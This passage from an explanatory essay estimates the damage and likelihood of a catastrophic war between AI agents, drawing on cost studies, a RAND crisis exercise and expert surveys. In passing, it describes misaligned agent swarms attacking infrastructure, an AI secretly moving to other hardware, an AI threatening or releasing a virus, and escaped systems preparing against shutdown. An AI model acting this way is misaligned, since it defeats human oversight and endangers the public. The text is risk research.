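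The figure for national paralysis is much less reliable. Stix and colleagues get $25.4 trillion by taking the damage Hurricane Maria did to Puerto Rico, worth 87 per cent of the island's yearly output, and applying the same share to the American economy. A hurricane wrecks homes and roads, which a cyberattack mostly wouldn't. But a whole country in trouble couldn't count on the kind of help Puerto Rico received.

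Any total that includes deaths also depends on the dollar value assigned to each life. At $50,000 each, a million deaths cost $50 billion, about ten times as much as the CrowdStrike failure. American regulators use a value above $13 million, which raises the total to more than $13 trillion. Such figures are useful for comparing damage to property and trade, but they are a poor measure of how bad a disaster would be for the people in it.

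In 2015 the London insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at the University of Cambridge studied a narrower scenario in more detail, in which malware damages 50 power generators in the north-eastern United States and cuts off power to 93 million people. They estimated that damaged equipment, lost sales by electricity companies and other businesses, and supply chain disruption would cost $243 billion, or about $2,600 for each person who lost power. In the most extreme version, the total was more than $1 trillion.

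In a September 2026 essay, quoted at length in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei warns of an internet takeover and mentions losses of a similar size. He argues that the Hugging Face attack did little economic damage only because the agents weren't capable enough. He thinks a stronger, equally misaligned swarm could do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", and later ones still more. Damage of $300 billion would equal that of 30 NotPetya attacks but be less than 0.3 per cent of the world's yearly output.

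He doesn't explain how he reached the figure. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that he gave few details of how a takeover would happen. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that an ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run once it has infected its machines, while AI agents need models and a lot of compute. A company that sells access to a model can cut off agents that use it. Attackers with an open-weight model don't depend on such a company, but they still have to pay for machines.

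Agents might not pay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technology, told the Associated Press (in a story republished by ABC News) that a system could move to hardware without the owners' knowledge. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could do many billions of dollars of damage by breaking into a few widely used software providers.

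Amodei's cost estimate therefore seems more plausible than his claim about the entire internet. Losses in the Lloyd's scenario reached $243 billion with 50 generators, and NotPetya did $10 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. But losses of that size would be a catastrophe in the sense used here only if water, medicine or food also failed for a long time.

### What extinction would take

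Turchin and Denkenberger go much further and call it "clear that human extinction is possible" if AI systems fight a war on Earth. They support this mainly by comparing such a war with nuclear war.

Losing infrastructure would almost certainly not be enough to cause human extinction. Around 1800, about a billion people lived without electricity or factory-made fertiliser. People today couldn't quickly return to that life, because few have the animals, tools or skills, and billions might die in the attempt. But to cause extinction, an AI war would also need some way to kill everyone else, including farmers who buy almost nothing and people on remote islands.

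A war between AI systems could become a catastrophe if one side used a biological weapon. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI system indifferent to people might threaten to release a deadly virus unless a rival that cared about them gave in. If the rival refused, the system might release it. To cause human extinction, the virus would still have to reach isolated groups and kill practically everyone it infected.

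A young AI system might also try to kill people, perhaps by provoking a nuclear war, to stop them from building a rival. Turchin and Denkenberger think a system able to build much more advanced technology could probably take over without killing anyone. Killing everyone would also make little sense for a system that still needed human workers.

A nuclear war would harm far more people than a blackout, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Such a famine would be the worst disaster in history, but billions of people would survive it. The risk of starvation would be greater if a war between AI systems had also destroyed industry, since factories that can make food without sunlight are one of the best defences against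 failed harvests.

An AI war could cause human extinction, but only if it also involved a weapon capable of killing everyone or a deliberate effort to do so. A catastrophe with millions of deaths could happen without either.

### Time, stockpiles and a short war

Most of the things that limit the damage do so by giving people more time to respond. Suppose a country has four months' food and needs six months to reorganise its farms and transport. If it immediately cuts rations by a third, the food will last the full six months. If it waits three months, it will have only one month's food left at full rations, and the same cut will stretch that to six weeks, half the time it still needs.

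Regions that can run on their own also help stop a national breakdown from becoming a global one. A district with its own hydroelectric station, wells and farms can keep going and later send help to others. It loses this advantage if its equipment relies on software in a distant data centre, and *No Place to Hide?* notes that societies become more vulnerable to such failures as they use more digital technology. Manual controls and trained staff can reduce that vulnerability, as they did in Ukraine in 2015.

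People also improvise by sharing generators, boiling water over wood fires and mending machines with parts from other broken ones. This works well for simple equipment but poorly for insulin or microchips, so it would probably save more people from thirst and cold than from a shortage of medicines.

The war might also be short. Agents need compute, so if they disable enough data centres they will lose their own means of fighting. But the harm can last much longer than the war. If agents destroyed twenty of a region's large transformers in an hour of fighting, replacing them might take two years. Most services could be back within weeks if agents had spent a month locking each other out of accounts but damaged no equipment.

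### Countermeasures that harm the people they protect

Governments would try to stop the agents, but some of the available methods would cut off the same services as the war. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which current and former American officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, power and water has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

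The players wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted that the government could. It had no list of the systems most at risk, private companies owned most of them, and many came from abroad. Some players suggested built-in physical off switches, since an agent in control of a machine could ignore a command to turn off. Others worried about what such switches would mean for security and civil rights. All four groups discussed the need for backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

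The players also disagreed about whether civilians should help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Some feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover. The players' ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area.

Smith and colleagues show that experienced people, given a crisis like this, quickly turn to shutdowns whose side effects they can't estimate. The exercise doesn't show that such an attack could happen, because the organisers wrote the attack into the scenario. Each run lasted two hours, and analysts outnumbered officials in three of the four runs.

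Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, compared three worldwide countermeasures in a separate RAND paper the same year. Governments could release specialised AI systems to hunt a rogue one, shut down the internet, or explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce electromagnetic pulses. He found serious problems with all three. The hunters might also escape control, and using them would itself be a small war between AI systems. An internet shutdown would stop payments, deliveries and many repairs, while nuclear pulses could cause the global loss of electricity that ALLFED studies. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect people to consider switching off the internet or the world's electricity, or even nuclear strikes, but think an escaped system would probably have prepared for this.

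A smaller shutdown does less harm, but it has to include the data centres the agent is using. Suppose an agent occupies 5 of a country's 100 large data centres. If the government knows which five, it can switch them off and keep 95 per cent of the country's capacity. If it can only narrow the search to 40, it has to switch off all 40 to be sure of stopping the agent, and hospitals and banks may be among the customers it cuts off.

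With two agents at war, the government would also have to decide whether to disconnect both at once. If it could disconnect only one, the other might win and could then take over the machines its rival had lost, unless the government kept them switched off.

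## How likely a catastrophic AI war is

No major survey or forecasting exercise has published a probability for a catastrophic war between AI systems. Researchers have instead estimated the chance of broader disasters that could include one, such as AI causing a million deaths by any route. These estimates put some limits on what probability is reasonable for a catastrophic AI war.

### The nearest published figures

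An August 2020 survey of researchers in AI safety and governance covered AI war only as part of broader categories. Of the 135 researchers invited, 75 replied. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and judge how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. The median answer for each was between 10 and 12.5 per cent. One of the five was called "war", but it meant a war between humans that advances in AI had made possible or worse. An AI war would have fallen partly under another scenario, in which several AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically, and partly under "other scenarios", which had a median of 20 per cent. The researchers disagreed widely, and for each scenario at least one of them gave 70 per cent or more.

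Those answers assume that a catastrophe happens. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Taking 20 per cent of 5 per cent gives 1 per cent for all the "other scenarios" together. This estimate is very crude, since different people answered the two surveys. It also leaves out wars that kill millions but don't threaten humanity's survival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the 2023 respondents probably didn't count catastrophes of that size, such as a war between great powers over AI.

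The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. Attendees at a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave an average of about 50 per cent on a similar question. Among individual experts, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong in general at 20 per cent, and Amodei has put it at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

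Two newer studies used lower thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts about two events, one fairly small and one enormous.

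| Experts | Event | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks by 2030 | 21% (mean) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophe from competition between AI developers or states by 2030 | 17% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | 62% (median) |
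| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2050 | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid (medians) |

None of these rows is about AI systems fighting each other. "Competition" in the second row means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. Saeri and colleagues also had a closer category, risks from several interacting agents, but it covers more than conflict. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

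The study's figures are probably too high for a catastrophe measured in deaths. The Lloyd's blackout scenario would count as catastrophic for its $243 billion in losses alone. But the study's severity scale, shown in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, rates the collapse of a country's infrastructure as only "severe", one level below catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be unusually worried about AI and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of a much larger AI catastrophe, with 800 million deaths, at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

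The last row of the table does set an upper limit on the probability of an AI war that kills a tenth of humanity, because such a war would be one kind of AI catastrophe. If the experts' 5 per cent is right, that probability is at most 5 per cent. A war that killed a million people could be considerably more likely, because that is far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people.

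Some groups have avoided giving probabilities. Stix and colleagues estimated the financial cost of their scenarios but deliberately not their likelihood, although they think society will very probably face the threat of losing control of AI at some point. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of leadership in AI. This does not show how likely they thought a catastrophe was, because people can find a risk intolerable at 1 per cent or at 30.

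### Multiplying the premises

Without a published figure, one option is to estimate each step of the argument and multiply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does this for the claim that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. Developers can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works, at a cost they can afford (65 per cent).
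2. They have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent).
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

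Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his premises gives about 5 per cent. A year later, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Using low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

The argument for a catastrophic AI war has five premises, from the rise of comparable rivals to the scale of the damage. These invented values show how much the product depends on them:

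| Probability of each premise, given the earlier ones | Probability of a catastrophic AI war |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 33% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 1,000, although someone could defend 0.2 or 0.8 for several of the premises. Raising the probability of every premise from 0.5 to 0.6 more than doubles the answer, to 8 per cent, and few people could say which of those two values they believe. The multiplication is correct but adds no evidence, so it is more useful for finding out where two people disagree than for estimating the probability of a catastrophic war.

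### How the method can mislead

Yudkowsky calls one misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74 per cent. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the probabilities for the later stages should have been higher.

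Nate Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain choose probabilities near 50 per cent, so an argument with *n* steps ends up near 1 in 2^*n* whatever its subject. With five steps that is 1 in 32, the 3 per cent in the table above. Soares's own probabilities gave 77 per cent with a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument and 69 per cent with all six steps, so the number of steps affected his estimate even though he was watching for the problem.

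Premises about AI war could easily share a cause. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that developers are careless about security and about how their agents treat each other. Each of five premises has a probability of 0.8 if developers are careless and 0.2 if they are careful. Judged alone, each premise has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the five together gives 3 per cent. But the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent if developers are careless and 0.03 per cent if they are careful, which averages to about 16 per cent. Estimating each premise conditional on the earlier ones would give the right answer, but the estimates would have to rise from 0.50 for the first premise to 0.68, 0.76, 0.79 and 0.80 for the others, and few people adjust that much for events they are only imagining.

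The premises can also be negatively correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI war would wreck the industry both sides need. If it would, the two sides have a 10 per cent chance of fighting, and a war has a 90 per cent chance of being catastrophic. If it wouldn't, those chances are 90 per cent and 10 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5), but the chance of a catastrophic war is 9 per cent in either case.

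The estimate from a chain can also be too low because the chain may leave out other routes to the same result. Two agents with compatible aims might fight because each mistakes the other for an attacker, so the first premise isn't strictly necessary. If commercial agents, military agents and escaped systems each had an independent 3 per cent chance of starting a catastrophic war, the total chance would be almost 9 per cent. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding routes can mislead too. Someone who lists ten independent routes and gives each a modest-looking 5 per cent will arrive at a total of about 40 per cent.

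Multiplying probabilities can still be valid despite these problems. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, a story that requires every one of its parts to happen. When premises share a cause, he suggests making the cause a separate premise. A participant in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, said in a discussion quoted under Yudkowsky's post that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

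*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses the claim that people also make the opposite mistake, failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain at all. If ten steps each have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35 per cent, which is lower than most people would guess. Added detail makes people overestimate even more. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension, and gave a higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A vivid story about two AI agents blacking out a port city could have the same effect. Carlsmith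 had a similar doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go".

### Other kinds of rivalry

Another approach is to ask how often similar rivals have fought. Wars between states seem the natural comparison, although states can't copy themselves or read each other's plans, and they usually need weeks to prepare for a war. The Correlates of War Project, which collects data on armed conflict, counts 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years. Only a handful killed a million people or more. The rate looks much lower per pair of states, because today's roughly 195 states form almost 19,000 pairs, most of which have never fought. But if AI agents have billions of dealings with each other, even a tiny rate of fighting would produce many fights.

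Feuds between malware authors suggest that fighting is common when rivals want the same machines and nobody can make them stop. They also suggest that such fighting rarely kills many people, since the worst feuds caused days of disruption. But the authors were human, and most wanted the machines to keep working so they could make money from them. Their programs couldn't plan, and none was meant to bring down a power grid.

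Trading algorithms interact millions of times a day and seldom cause a crash like the one in May 2010. This is some evidence that a catastrophic AI war is unlikely, but it is limited because exchanges can intervene and the algorithms can't attack each other's computers.

The peaceful record of firms supports a low estimate for AI war only if someone can punish the AI agents or their owners. Hundreds of millions of firms compete without violence, but most of them answer to courts and police. Drug gangs can't take their disputes to court, and they kill each other. The English and Dutch East India Companies had their own soldiers and traded far from any court that could restrain both, and they fought over the spice trade in the seventeenth century.

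These comparisons suggest that small fights between AI agents are likely and that catastrophic ones are much rarer. For the period to 2050, a probability of 90 per cent seems reasonable for each of the first three premises, because a single serious fight anywhere would satisfy them. The probability of damage to infrastructure might then be 50 per cent. If the chance of that damage killing a million people is 5 per cent, the combined probability is about 2 per cent. It falls to 0.4 per cent if that chance is 1 per cent, and rises to 7 per cent if it is 20 per cent. All of these inputs are guesses, but they suggest that most of the disagreement is about the final premise, the number of deaths, for which the evidence is thinnest.

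### What should change the estimate

New evidence should change the estimate according to how much more likely that evidence is if the world is heading for a catastrophic AI war than if it isn't. Suppose the estimate is 3 per cent. Suppose also that the chance of a serious fight between agents from different developers, outside a test and within the next year, is 60 per cent if the world is heading for such a war and 15 per cent if it isn't. A fight of this kind should then raise the estimate to about 11 per cent, and a year without one should lower it to about 1.4 per cent.

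| Observation | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents from different developers attack each other outside tests | Raises it | Most known fights were between copies of one model |
| A fight between agents cuts off a public service | Raises it | It would show that such fights can reach bystanders |
| An escaped agent keeps running for months despite efforts to remove it | Raises it | Nobody could end a war by switching off one side |
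| States let cyber agents retaliate without human approval | Raises it | Fighting could spread before anyone understood it |
| Agents from different developers make agreements that people can check, and keep them when cheating would pay | Lowers it | It would show that rivals can solve the commitment problem |
| Operators restart a large grid during a realistic cyberattack exercise | Lowers it | Blackouts would be shorter |
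| Governments use a hotline to stop a real runaway agent | Lowers it | An accident would be less likely to start a war between states |

Some of this evidence will be hard to interpret. Companies may hide fights between their agents, so a year with no reported fights could still have had some. If one developer pulled far ahead of the rest, AI war would become less likely once its lead was secure, but its rivals would have more reason to attack before then.
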